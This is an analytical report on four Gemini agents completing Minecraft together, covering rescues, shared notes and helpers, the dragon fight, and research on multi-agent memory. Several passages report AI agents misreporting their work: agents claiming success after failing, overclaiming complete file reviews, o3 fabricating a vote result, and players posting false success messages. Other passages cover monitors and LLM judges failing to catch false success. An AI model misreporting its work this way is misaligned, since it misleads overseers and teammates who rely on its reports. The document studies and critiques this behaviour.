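auratian's death was of a kind that leaves time for a rescue. Water doesn't damage items, so the eyes were in no danger except from the timer. But the timer was running. Had auratian drowned alone, the server might have unloaded the chunk and stopped the clock. With bulicame eight meters away, the chunk stayed loaded. The same closeness made the rescue easy once bulicame knew about it, since the swim itself would take only seconds.

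The two agents must have spent nearly all of the time reading and writing. One noticed the death and posted the warning, and then bulicame's agent had to read it and write a program to fetch the eyes. Cycles in the run averaged 140 seconds, 84 of them spent between programs. At that pace, each agent needs an average of 70 seconds to reach the end of a program and another 84 to start the next one. Two agents in a row would need 2 × (70 + 84) = 308 seconds, and the eyes would have disappeared after 300.

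The actual rescue took about 150 seconds, half of this report's estimate of 308 seconds, which assumes cycles of equal length. This was probably partly luck, because programs happened to end at the right moment. An agent that sees an emergency can also write a short program without much thought. It also helped that two teammates sent the warning. If two agents finish their programs at random moments within 140 seconds, the earlier one finishes after 47 seconds on average, compared with 70 for one agent alone. The duplicate message therefore gave bulicame a better chance of hearing in time.

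The contents of the messages mattered too. A Minecraft server normally announces in the chat that a player has drowned, but without giving the player's position or what they were carrying. With the coordinates, bulicame could write a program straight away instead of searching or asking. Bulicame's agent also knew from the deadline that it should drop whatever it was doing. If it had learned only that auratian had lost the eyes, it would have had to guess how urgent the matter was.

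Giving all twelve eyes to one player makes it more likely that the full set arrives, but also more likely that the team loses every eye. Suppose each player has an 80% chance of arriving safely, and that deaths are independent. A single carrier delivers all twelve eyes 80% of the time and loses them all 20% of the time. If four players carry three each, all twelve arrive only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), but the chance of losing them all drops to about one in 600. The average loss is 2.4 eyes either way. A single carrier is better when the team has no spares and can recover what it drops, since a rescuer then has only one place to go. Splitting the load is better when a loss is likely to be permanent, as with the powder in the Nether.

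### Letting news interrupt an action

bulicame could act on the warning only after its own program had ended. That is a feature of the way DeepMind connected its agents to the game, and other designs exist. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Minecraft*, built agents that plan and act at the same time, and that can break off an action when something more important comes up.

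Each of their agents runs two processes in parallel. In the planning process, a language model repeatedly receives the agent's surroundings, the latest team chat and the current action. It outputs a proposed next action and a flag for whether that action is urgent. The proposal goes into a buffer that holds one action, replacing any earlier proposal. The acting process finishes the current action and then starts whatever is in the buffer, unless the new action is flagged as urgent, in which case it switches to it immediately.

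Most proposals in such a system never run. An agent may plan three times during a long mining job, but it uses only the last plan when the job is done. This keeps the agent from acting on outdated information. However, sending a chat message can be an action like any other, so a later plan can overwrite a message before the agent has sent it. Li and colleagues' agents have another channel that avoids this problem. After each round of planning, the model also writes a short message about what the agent currently observes, which goes directly into the team's memory.

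The memory automatically updates each agent's position, health, inventory and surroundings about once a second, whereas DeepMind's players shared only what they chose to write. In a case like auratian's drowning, these records would have included the dead character's last position, and a planner could have looked it up without waiting for a teammate's message.

One example in the paper resembles the rescue. An agent called Steve has 1.2 of its 20 health points left in a fight with the Ender Dragon when a human player tells it in the chat to stop and heal. Steve's planner proposes eating a golden apple and sets the flag, and Steve stops attacking.

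Running the two processes in parallel also saves time. If an agent plans and acts in turn, each step takes the planning time plus the acting time. If it plans the next action during the current one, each step takes only the longer of the two, apart from the first plan and the last action. DeepMind's players had about 84 seconds between programs and 56 seconds of action, so working in parallel could shorten their average cycle by at most 40%, from 140 seconds to 84, by this report's calculation. However, the agents wrote each program after reading the result of the last one, and an agent that writes the next program too early doesn't yet know whether it found iron. They also used the time between programs for notes and tools.

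Li and colleagues tested their system on Alibaba's model Qwen-Plus, in a game that kept running while the agents planned. Their most direct test of the design was combat between two teams with identical supplies, one using the parallel system and the other planning and acting in turn. Over ten trials for each team size, the parallel teams had a clear advantage. Li and colleagues attributed this mainly to interruption, which let agents switch targets or heal in the middle of a fight. But the opposing teams lacked both interruption and the ability to plan while acting, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. In fights against the game's strongest monsters, teams also did worse without either the parallel design or the shared memory.

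Three agents never beat the Ender Dragon in 12 trials. Five agents won 41.7% of the time, ten won 91.7%, and twenty won every time, in an average of 2.9 minutes. The researchers gave these agents diamond armor, bows, and arrows and teleported them to the fight.

Teamwork helped less evenly with gathering materials. Three agents made a set of diamond armor in 13.7 minutes on average, while a single agent took 28.3. For a set of iron tools, the times were 7.8 and 8.5 minutes. Li and colleagues blame chains of dependent steps and agents crowding the same places. Diamond armor needs 24 diamonds, which several agents can look for at once. Four iron tools need so little iron that agents spend most of the time on the steps leading up to it. Several agents can also collect pearls and blaze rods at once, since every kill counts towards the total, but finding the first fortress is more like the steps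 before the iron.

Li and colleagues' agents also relied on a large library of ready-made skills that DeepMind's did not have. A single command such as "obtain a diamond" made the software work out and carry out every earlier step, from wood to iron pickaxe. When Li and colleagues removed this feature, a single agent could still make a crafting table and usually wooden tools, but never a stone tool. DeepMind's agents had stone tools within six minutes, using programs they wrote themselves. The models probably explain most of the difference, so the two projects' figures are weak evidence of which way of connecting an agent to the game is better.

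The skill library also makes interruption safer, because the researchers wrote the skills in advance and could make sure that each one stops cleanly. DeepMind's agents wrote new code for nearly every action, and stopping that code at an arbitrary point can leave a character halfway across a bridge over lava, or with its items half moved into a chest. Constant planning, with one model call every ten seconds for each player, would also have taken about 39,000 calls over the run by this report's calculation, compared with the roughly 24,000 that the players actually made.

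A DeepMind agent could have gained part of the benefit without any new design by writing its longer programs to return early, at a safe point, when a teammate sent a message. The agent could then decide whether to continue the old job.

### Lighting the portal

Each of the twelve slots in an End portal's frame has a 10% chance of holding an eye when the game generates the room, so a portal needs 10.8 more eyes on average, and about 28% of portals need all twelve. The team had recovered all of auratian's eyes, so it had enough for any frame.

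The players lit the portal 13 hours and 17 minutes into the run, 2 hours and 34 minutes after making their first eyes. Walking to the stronghold took very little of that time. The team was in the End 16 minutes after lighting the portal, with just over half of the run left.

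## Sharing lessons and revising the plan against the dragon

All four players crafted through the same library, so each could have lost time to a quirk in how Mineflayer handles crafting. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the team about the quirk and explained how to avoid it. Faldor and colleagues count 655 programs, almost a quarter of the total, that contain a helper function with the fix. All four players wrote some of them.

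The helper function, a named piece of code that later programs can run, made the lesson much easier to keep because an agent only needed to know which function to call. Without it, an agent would have had to remember gyldenia's warning every time it crafted something, and could have lost the warning the next time its context was compacted.

The code probably spread through the shared memory, where the players kept notes on the quirks of their tools. A 256-character chat message can describe a fix but can seldom hold a whole function. Each agent may also have written its own version from gyldenia's description, which a coding agent could do quickly.

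### Stopping leftover code

The agents kept 146 pieces of state and code from one program to the next, including 42 helper functions. One function counted items, and another walked the character to a destination within a time limit. A background loop kept the character afloat in water, which helped because the agents spent a lot of time reading and writing while their characters stood idle.

Another helper dealt with programs that ran out of time. When a program reaches its time limit, the client stops waiting for it, but the JavaScript code may keep running. If the agent then sends a new program, the character receives commands from both. The old code might still be walking it towards iron ore while the new code tries to make it run from a monster.

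The players solved this with a counter that made leftover code stop itself. Such a counter is usually a number shared by all the programs. Each program raises it by one when it starts and stores the result. While repeating a task, the program keeps comparing its stored number with the current one and stops if they differ, since that means a newer program has started. janesick's program for tracking a thrown Eye of Ender probably used this method, since its loop ran only while a function named `isCancelled` returned false.

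The counter appears in 1,519 programs (55%). It works only if the agent builds the check into each long program, because a loop without the check can't detect that the number has changed. Short programs that finish well within their limit don't need the counter, so it may already be in nearly all the programs that do.

### A rule, then its cause

In the Nether, a Ghast's fireball destroyed a pile of the team's dropped items. auratian posted a rule for everyone, and two minutes later janesick posted the root cause and a fix. That is less than an average cycle of play, so janesick must have answered almost at once or already been looking into the loss.

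A rule is quick to write and follow, but it covers only the situations its author had in mind. Suppose, as an invented example, that auratian had told the others not to drop items near a Ghast. A player who knew the reason, that fire and explosions destroy dropped items, would also know not to leave them beside lava. Knowing the reason also helps a player decide when the rule no longer applies.

The players also repaired their route. When a Ghast blew a hole in the bridge they had built across a lava lake, they patched it with basalt, a dark volcanic rock. They also built a shelter next to the fortress's blaze spawner, the block that keeps producing blazes, and called it the South Pillbox. A name like this is shorter than three coordinates and easier to recognize in a message, but it helps only readers who know where the place is, so somebody has to write down the location too.

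### What to post and what to keep

The best place for information depends largely on how long it stays true. The location of auratian's twelve drowned eyes was useful for five minutes, and bulicame had to see it without looking for it, so chat was a good place for it. A portal's coordinates stay the same for the whole run, and a player may first need them hours after somebody posts them, so they belong in the notes.

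The crafting quirk was worth putting in both the chat and the notes. A chat warning could reach teammates who were about to craft something, and a note would remain after their contexts were compacted. Plans for the next ten minutes are harder to share, because teammates need to know that a job is taken, but a permanent note saying so will soon be wrong.

Designers of agent teams have similarly moved from separate to shared memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes early teams whose members had separate memories and exchanged messages, which led to repeated information, fragmented context and a lot of communication. Later designs gave all members a common store, which reduced duplication but caused clutter and conflicts when several agents wrote at once.

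The most useful notes often include how the team reached a result. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that software teams log their design decisions, data teams track where their data came from, and scientific teams record hypotheses, results and reviews. It adds that teams benefit from remembering which member is good at what. For the Minecraft players, a note that an attack on the dragon had failed would have been more useful if it also gave the dragon's health before and after.

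### Unread, outdated and mistaken notes

An agent sees chat automatically but has to decide to open a note. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on that decision. They gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a shared store for intermediate results, but didn't tell them it was shared. Two of the agents each had half of the same problem. For example, one could work out that the digits of its number added up to 34, but the answer was 34 times a digit sum that only the other agent could calculate.

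Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read an entry by another agent in all 50 trials when the instructions included the phrase "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only 1 of 50 without it. Without the phrase, they still looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, but didn't return after their partner had written something. Two separately built versions of the experiment gave the same result.

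The Minecraft players knew they had teammates and a shared memory, so they had more reason to check it. But they could still make the same mistake by checking too early. A player that reads the notes before leaving for the Nether misses anything a teammate writes during the trip. A brief chat message telling everyone to reread the notes would solve this.

In one of Abrahamsson and colleagues' trials, two agents with unrelated problems both saved their result as "eighth_term", and the second result overwrote the first. The first agent later read 77 where it had written 52, recognized the mistake and submitted 52. A Minecraft player would have a harder time noticing that a teammate's note about one chest had replaced its own note about another, because both sets of coordinates would look plausible.

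Notes can also go out of date, and agents are bad at checking notes that sound settled. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line notes from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two. One note warned against reusing a discount that had hurt customer retention. A newer record had withdrawn the warning, but the agents could find this out only if they chose to check that note. They checked it in about one trial in five and followed the outdated warning in about three in four.

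The agents almost always accepted the correction once they saw it. When Nakayashiki made sure that one of the two lookups went to the outdated note, they followed the newer record in 145 of 150 trials. They also did much better without a forced lookup when given a one-sentence instruction to prefer checking notes that limit an option they were considering. Showing the date of the latest source beside each note made no clear difference, so a team can't rely on timestamps to get its members to check.

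Rules about danger are especially likely to stay in use after the danger has passed. If players all follow a note against standing somewhere, they won't find out when the place becomes safe. An agent in Nakayashiki's experiment could check a note by asking for its source, but a Minecraft player might have to risk its character and everything it carries to check one.

A note can go out of date without anyone contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes 400 scenarios in which a new fact undermines an old one without directly contradicting it. For example, if a person who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg, the model should stop suggesting bike routes. The best system tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Systems often found the new fact but failed to act on it. Those tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both older than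 Gemini 4 Argon, which may do better.

The Minecraft equivalent would be a note that a chest holds 15 pearls, followed by a message that the team has made 12 eyes. A reader can infer that the chest is nearly empty, though nobody has said so.

Mistaken notes cause more trouble in a group because others copy them. The survey *Empowering Real-World* (2025) cites evidence that agents tend to repeat stored experiences that resemble their current task, and recommends careful rules for adding and deleting entries. Shared code carries the same risk, since a bug in a helper that appears in 655 programs would spread as widely as its author's fix.

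*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists two further problems: contradictory entries that nobody resolves and entries that no longer show where they came from. Missing sources make contradictions harder to resolve, because a reader who finds two conflicting notes about the dragon needs to know which player saw what, and when.

### Rules for the End

The team entered the End 13 hours and 33 minutes into the run and needed another 13 hours and 41 minutes to win. The dragon killed the players 69 times. Unlike the agents that Li and colleagues teleported to the dragon in diamond armor, DeepMind's players had to find their own equipment and make their own way back after each death.

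They arrived on a small obsidian platform separated from the main island, then built a bridge across the gap and a staircase up the island's cliff. Between attempts, they studied the dragon's internal state, which Mineflayer makes available to programs. This included a number for the dragon's current behavior phase, such as circling or having landed.

The players wrote three rules from these attempts: never wait on the arrival platform, approach the dragon only while it is perched, and leave the End to reset the dragon if it gets stuck.

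The platform is only five blocks wide, and a hit from the dragon can throw a character over the edge into the void below, where it dies. Waiting there was particularly dangerous for these characters because they stood still while the agents thought. A perched dragon sits on a low structure in the middle of the island, within reach of a sword. With the phase number, an agent could write this rule into a program that waited for the dragon to land and attacked at once. If the agent had instead waited to read about the landing in a program's output, the dragon might have taken off again before the agent's next program ran.

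Leaving the End was harder, because it has no working exit until the dragon is dead. The players jumped into the void, as human players sometimes do, and reappeared at their beds in the Overworld. Players lose whatever they carry into the void, so they have to store their valuables first or replace them later.

Seventeen and a half hours into the run, the dragon was stuck, so all four players jumped to their deaths within six minutes. The server unloads the End only when no player is in it, so one player staying behind would have made the other three deaths useless. Most jobs in the run still made progress if one player was late, but this one had to wait for the slowest player.

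Six minutes was quick for agents that read messages only between programs. Suppose one player proposes the exit while the other three are at random points in 140-second cycles. The last of them reads the message after 105 seconds on average, then takes another 84 seconds to write its next program, for a total of 189 seconds, or just over three minutes. This report's estimate assumes that all cycles are equally long. It would leave the players less than three minutes to settle any questions, reach the edge and fall.

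### The crystals

The rules helped the players survive and get close to the dragon, but they didn't stop it from healing. About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that the ten End crystals kept restoring it to full health.

The dragon has 200 health points, and a crystal within range restores two of them per second. At that rate, a single crystal could restore 168 points in the 84 seconds an agent spent on average between programs, so the dragon could regain nearly all the health it had lost. A skilled human attacks almost continuously and may be able to outpace the healing. Attacking the dragon while the crystals stood was close to hopeless for agents that had to stop and write programs between attacks.

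auratian also worked out how to reach the crystals without a pickaxe. A player stacks dirt under its character to climb beside the obsidian pillar, punches the crystal, and digs back down by hand. Human players often shoot the crystals from the ground with a bow, which is faster but takes a bow, arrows and good aim.

Dirt suited a team that kept dying, because a character that reappears at its bed without equipment can dig up more with its bare hands, whereas it would have to recover or replace a lost diamond pickaxe before trying again. The method was still dangerous, because a crystal explodes when hit and the climber stands right beside it, high above the ground. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* credits the stacked dirt with solving the fight. The players also had to stop targeting the dragon first.

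The team destroyed all ten crystals over four hours and forty minutes, an average of 28 minutes each. gyldenia learned a plan that auratian had devised and used it to destroy six of them. The last crystal fell 26 hours and 34 minutes into the run.

Earlier, the players could wound the dragon, die, and return to find it at full health. Targeting the crystals let them keep their progress between attempts, because a destroyed crystal stays destroyed even if the player dies. It also let them work on different pillars without having to attack at the same moment.

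Once the crystals were gone, damage to the dragon lasted too. The players' programs tracked its falling health, and bulicame killed it 27 hours and 14 minutes into the run, about forty minutes after the last crystal was destroyed. bulicame had 2.5 of its 20 health points left. If bulicame had died first, a teammate could have continued the fight against a weakened dragon.

### Why the plan came so late

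The team spent more than seven hours in the End before its plan took into account that the crystals heal the dragon, even though this is one of the best-known facts about the fight and Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training. Faldor and colleagues do not explain the delay, so any reason given for it would be a guess.

The players may have known about the crystals but believed they couldn't reach them. auratian's remark that no pickaxe was needed makes most sense if someone had assumed one was. If so, the players were missing the dirt they needed to reach the crystals.

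They may also have concentrated on whatever had just killed them. The three rules deal with immediate obstacles: a dangerous platform, a badly timed attack and a stuck dragon. A team can keep improving its attack this way without asking whether it should attack something else first. Shared notes may encourage this, because a player who reads three rules about approaching the dragon will probably try to approach it better.

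Or the agents may have had the knowledge and failed to use it, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) demonstrates this gap in Gemma 2 27B, a much older and smaller Google model, using a method for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The method scores each option by its average reward so far, plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried. Gemma could write out the method and calculate the scores roughly correctly, but it didn't reliably pick the option with the highest score. From the outside, the agents' behavior looks similar, since they kept attacking the dragon and left the crystals alone.

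It is hard to tell from results alone whether agents missed a problem or noticed it and didn't act. The benchmark *STOCKTAKE* (2026) tests agents on long tasks with hidden changes, such as a failing supplier, that they have to infer from noisy symptoms. It measures how long an agent takes to detect a change separately from how well it acts on what it has inferred. The dragon fight could be analyzed the same way, since DeepMind recorded every program and chat message. If the players' early programs already searched for crystals, the team was slow to act, but if crystals first appear in the record around hour 21, the team probably overlooked them. The dragon's health readings would also show when an agent could first have noticed the healing.

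### Did the lessons hold?

DeepMind had told the agents to record what they learned so that no obstacle would hold them up twice, but they often failed to meet that standard. The players died 605 times before the win, mostly to monsters, and 22% of their programs (about 610) ended in an error.

The death and error totals need careful interpretation. At least four deaths were deliberate, because the players left the End by jumping into the void. A character that carried nothing lost little by dying, so an agent could reasonably take risks that would be foolish with twelve eyes of ender in its inventory. Many errors wasted only a minute, and an agent may learn something from reading the error message. However, the error total leaves out programs that run to the end but achieve nothing.

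The dragon caused 69 of the deaths, or 11%. On average, it killed each player about once every 48 minutes in the End, while each player died from any cause about once every 11 minutes over the whole run. Most of the deaths would still have happened even if the players had followed their rules for the dragon perfectly.

Many of those deaths may have resulted less from forgotten lessons than from the way the agents played, which left a character idle while its agent wrote the next program. An agent could know how to escape an Enderman and still lose its character if the monster arrived during that time. Code that keeps running can protect an idle character, as the loop for staying afloat did in water. The crafting fix and the counter may have spread so widely because agents could build them into their programs and didn't have to recall them at the right moment.

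The number of programs that use a helper shows that the agents adopted it, but not how many errors it prevented. That could be measured by comparing how often crafting failed before and after each player began using the fix. The rule about the arrival platform could be checked in a similar way, because the server log gives the time and cause of every death. If the rule worked, few visits to the End should have led to deaths on the platform after the players wrote it down.

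## Catching false reports and confirming the win

A team that coordinates by text will act on a false message as readily as on a true one. Faldor and colleagues describe two false messages from the run, and a player corrected each within three minutes. In one, auratian's program announced a success that had not happened. Two minutes later auratian retracted it, writing that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch".

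A branch is part of a program that should run only under some condition, and a guard is the test for that condition. auratian had evidently left out the guard, so the program posted the announcement anyway.

The following sketch, invented for this report, makes the same mistake. `mineDiamond` stands for whatever code walks the character to the ore and digs.

```js
try {
  await mineDiamond(bot);
} catch (err) {
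  console.log(err.message);
}
bot.chat('I have a diamond!');
```

If the digging fails with an error, the `catch` part prints the error and lets the program carry on, so the last line runs either way. A safer version replaces that line with a look in the inventory:

```js
const id = bot.registry.itemsByName.diamond.id;
const count = bot.inventory.count(id, null);
if (count > 0) {
  bot.chat(`Diamonds in my inventory: ${count}`);
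} else {
  bot.chat('I did not get a diamond.');
}
```

Without `try` and `catch`, an error would have stopped the program before it announced anything. A program that crashes is therefore less likely to mislead teammates than one that keeps going after an error. But some failures cause no error. If the character breaks the ore and the diamond falls into lava, every command has worked but the character doesn't get the diamond, and only the inventory check would reveal the failure.

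auratian could hardly have retracted the message sooner, since two minutes is slightly less than the run's average cycle of 140 seconds. It was still long enough for the others to be misled. If every cycle lasted 140 seconds, each teammate had an 86% chance of reading the false message before the retraction appeared, and the chance that all three did was 63% (both figures worked out here). A teammate who had read it would then write its next program believing it.

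### Twelve blaze powder that never arrived

The other false message came from janesick, who burned to death and one second later reported coming back with twelve blaze powder. gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. Twelve powder is enough for all twelve Eyes of Ender, so a team that believed the report would have thought its work at the fortress was finished.

One second is too short for an agent to read about a death and write a message, so janesick's program must have posted the report automatically. It may have lacked a guard, like auratian's, or had one that tested the wrong thing. By default, Mineflayer immediately brings a dead character back to its bed in the Overworld. A program that waited for the character to leave the Nether would have found it in the Overworld about a second after its death, and a powder count from before the trip would still have been twelve.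 This explanation is a guess, but it fits the timing and shows why a program should check for the powder itself rather than the character's arrival.

The contradiction was fairly easy to spot. The server announces deaths in the chat, so the death and the report of a safe return probably appeared next to each other in the output of gyldenia's next program. If janesick had miscounted the powder instead, nothing in the chat would have contradicted the count, and the others would have found out only when they went to use the powder.

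A true message can also become false later. The server saved the world every five minutes. It failed six times during the run, and each time it went back to the latest save. Suppose a player puts pearls in a chest and correctly reports it, but the server fails before the next save. After the restart, the chest is empty, but the message is still in the chat log.

### False reports by other agents

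Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that report success after failing. One set of runs used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, payment and shopping apps. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database, and automatic tests check whether it did the task. Agents built on two of the four designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whether or not they had done the task, much as auratian's program did. Advani excluded them because their reports carried no information. Agents built on the other two designs reported success in 75.8% of the failed runs for which they gave a status. The runs used old models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

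Advani also examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Agents claimed success in a little under half of their failed airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of their failed telecom tasks. This may be because the simulated telecom customer could check the result independently, much as a Minecraft player can open a teammate's chest or look at a portal. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom was the only domain with such a check, had only 15 false successes, and may have differed from the others in other ways.

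Agents also overstate how much work they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, completed none of its 40 reviews and gave a misleading report in 34 of them.

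In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to hand substantial parts of the review to subagents, which are helpers it starts itself. The agents then covered more of the files, but when they missed some, their reports were still misleading in a large majority of cases.

Smyth and colleagues count a report as an overclaim only if it contradicts evidence already in the agent's context. By that standard, auratian's announcement was not an overclaim when the program posted it, because the agent had not yet seen the result. It would have become close to one if auratian had read about the failure and not corrected the message.

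In a shared chat, one agent's error can spread to the others. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an example from the AI Village, a project in which agents with their own computers pursue common goals and talk in a group chat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that the charity Heifer International had declined to use their tool for checking eligibility for benefits but had "validated" it, when the charity had only declined. The other Claude agents repeated the claim in dozens of emails, and Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that the charity was deploying the tool globally. Opus had received a rejection of its own and recorded both that and the supposed validation in its memory, but it did not connect the two as gyldenia did.

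In the Village, Claude Sonnet 3.7 caught a false report by OpenAI's o3, which had made up the result of a vote on whether it should remain leader. Sonnet looked at the actual numbers and found that 9 of 13 votes had gone against o3.

Agents seem to misread evidence much less often than they misuse it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts agent teams' failures by type. Of 1,430 recorded runs in which agents mishandled evidence or a tool's output, 567 involved weak, fabricated or unsupported evidence. In 300, agents ignored a relevant result or failed to share it, and in 14 they misread a tool's output.

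Neither these figures nor the Minecraft team's own two corrections give its rate of false messages. The rate could be higher than two in 229 chat messages, or just under 1%, because Faldor and colleagues present the two corrections as examples, and a false message that nobody noticed would not have been corrected. Someone with the records could find the true rate by comparing every message with the game's events, which would take about 19 hours at five minutes per message.

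### The Observer

The Observer followed the session as a witness. DeepMind instructed it to check the players' claims against the record before reporting them, and to report fabricated results and specification gaming. Specification gaming means exploiting a flaw in a task or its scoring to meet the literal goal but not its intent. A hypothetical example is a player using a bug to make the server register a dragon kill without a fight.

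The Observer had to leave the game unchanged. It could intervene only if the environment failed, such as when a tool broke or the agents reached a usage limit, and never because of the players' strategy. It published a live report with a progress summary, a log of events it had verified, and its findings about the infrastructure. It reported no specification gaming or safety incidents.

The Observer never joined the game or ran a program in it, so it had to work from the records. The server log contains chat, deaths and advancements (the game's achievements), which is enough to compare janesick's report with the death one second earlier. The log doesn't list chest contents, so to check a claim about stored pearls, the Observer would have needed the output of a program that read chest inventories.

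These rules made the Observer more useful to people reading its report than to the players. Correcting a teammate's false message was presumably outside the Observer's job, because such a message is not a broken tool. Players made both published corrections.

The instruction to consult the record mattered because language models are poor at recognizing false success from a transcript. Advani asked five models to judge customer-service conversations and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to believe agents that ended confidently. When each method could flag 10% of the conversations, the best judge caught 13% of the false successes, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 72%. The judges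 were older models than Gemini 4 Argon, but an Observer that relied on the chat alone would have faced the same difficulty.

### A model checking its own copies

The Observer ran on the same model as the players, and models tend to be lenient towards their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code changes, either in the conversation that produced them or in a new one. On one set of coding problems, ratings given in a new conversation separated working code from broken code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its code in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply.

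Just telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias arose when the code appeared in the model's own turns of the conversation, and Khullar and colleagues note that moving the material to a new context largely avoids it. The Observer had its own machine and context, so it probably escaped most of this bias, although the experiments did not cover sessions as long as the Minecraft run.

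A new context does not help if the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic and general knowledge. One model solved a problem and another, or the same one, accepted or rejected the answer. The researchers measured the benefit of checking as

gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct)

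To take an invented example, if a model solves 60% of the problems and 75% of the answers its checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Lu and colleagues suggest that models favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning.

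*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a similar effect for questions about medical images. Six models judged answers without being told which model had written them. On average, they favored their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong.

The bias may be much smaller when there is an objective test. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) examined whether four models resisted corrections to their own drafts when a program had confirmed the corrections were right. The models showed little or no resistance.

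The Observer's findings therefore deserve different amounts of trust. If it confirmed from the server log that a player had died or entered the End, it hardly matters which model it ran on. Deciding whether a trick counts as specification gaming takes more judgment, and a copy of the players' model is likely to judge fairness the same way they do. Reading the dragon's behavior phase was clearly allowed, because DeepMind supplied the library that reveals it. A second Observer running on another company's model would have been a better check on less obvious cases.

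### Human review and the server log

DeepMind's researchers also checked the logs by hand. Faldor and colleagues mention "manual reviews of the logs" when they report no safety incidents, but a "manual review of a sample of the logs" when they report no cheating or specification gaming. These may be separate reviews, or the same review described more exactly the second time.

A sample can easily miss rare behavior. The paper doesn't give the size of the reviewers' sample. If they read 300 of the 2,783 programs, chosen at random, they would have a 96% chance of seeing an exploit that appeared in 28 programs, but only an 11% chance of seeing one that appeared in a single program.

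A computer can search every program for some kinds of cheating. Mineflayer can send server commands as chat lines that begin with a slash, so a player could have tried to give itself items that way, although the server had cheats switched off. None of the session's 2,839 programs, including 56 from after the win, used a server command, made a network request or referred to a web source.

Those searches cover only what the agents ran in the game. The agents could also search the web. Neither the chat nor the Observer's report mentions a web source, but that is only indirect evidence that no agent looked up a strategy. Looking one up would not have broken the rules of survival mode, but it would mean that less of the plan came from the model itself.

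The server log confirms the win without anyone having to judge the players' conduct. It contains the line "bulicame has made the advancement [Free the End]", 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program. The game awards this advancement for killing the Ender Dragon. A player could not have faked this line in chat, because the server puts the sender's name in front of every chat message.

Other records agree with the log. Output from the players' programs shows the dragon's health falling during the final fight. The saved world has a dragon egg on top of the exit portal, where the game places one when the first dragon dies.

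## How far teamwork explains the result

Dent (2026) wrote in *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, an article for the technology site Engadget, that the agents won "by sharing tips, threats and mistakes". Dent is therefore claiming that the team won, that its members coordinated, and that they won because they coordinated. The server log proves the win, and the shared chest of pearls and the recovery of auratian's twelve eyes are good evidence of coordination. But Faldor and colleagues describe one run by one team. We can't tell from its records how the same model would have done alone, and the researchers don't say that a lone agent would have failed.

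### What the players did without being told

Faldor and colleagues present the coordination under the heading "Emergent Behaviors". Researchers often use "emergent" for behavior that nobody specified in advance, but Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that DeepMind specified some of this behavior. The table sorts their five headings by how much of the behavior the instructions specified.

| Behavior | What the instructions contained | What the players worked out |
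|---|---|---|
| Specialization | A clause leaving the players to share the work | Who did what |
| Shared memory | A request to record mechanics, strategies and workarounds | What to record, such as the coordinates of chests and dangers |
| Their own tools | A request to build, refine and test tools | Which tools to build, such as the loop that keeps a character afloat |
| Looking out for each other | Nothing | Warnings and the recovery of dead teammates' items |
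| Corrections | A request to verify results and report honestly | Challenging a teammate's report |

The word "teamwork" fits the agents' warnings and rescues best. It fits their helper functions worst, because a lone agent with the same instructions would presumably have written some too. When auratian retracted its own false message, it was reporting honestly, as DeepMind had asked. gyldenia went further by questioning janesick's report of the blaze powder.

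A behavior that isn't in the instructions may still be in the training data, where people describe sharing chests and warning each other about lava. The run shows that the agents applied such habits without a prompt, but it can't show that they invented them.

Faldor and colleagues also counted how often each player showed each behavior by searching the 229 chat messages for simple patterns. One message could count towards several behaviors. This method is quick and anyone can repeat it, but it only measures wording. As a hypothetical example, a search for warnings that looked for "danger" or "careful" would miss "Ghast above the bridge" and wrongly count "no danger here". Messages repeated by a loop would also inflate the count.

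Pattern counts also miss any help that a player gave without writing about it, such as leaving bread in a chest. They include every warning sent, but don't show whether a teammate read it in time and did something different. Two people could label all 229 messages by hand in an afternoon and check how often they agree. Comparing each message with the recipient's next program would take longer, but it is possible because DeepMind kept every program.

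### The comparisons DeepMind did not run

Researchers would have to run the game again without teamwork to find out what it contributed. DeepMind's run included no such ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to measure its effect), and several would be useful.

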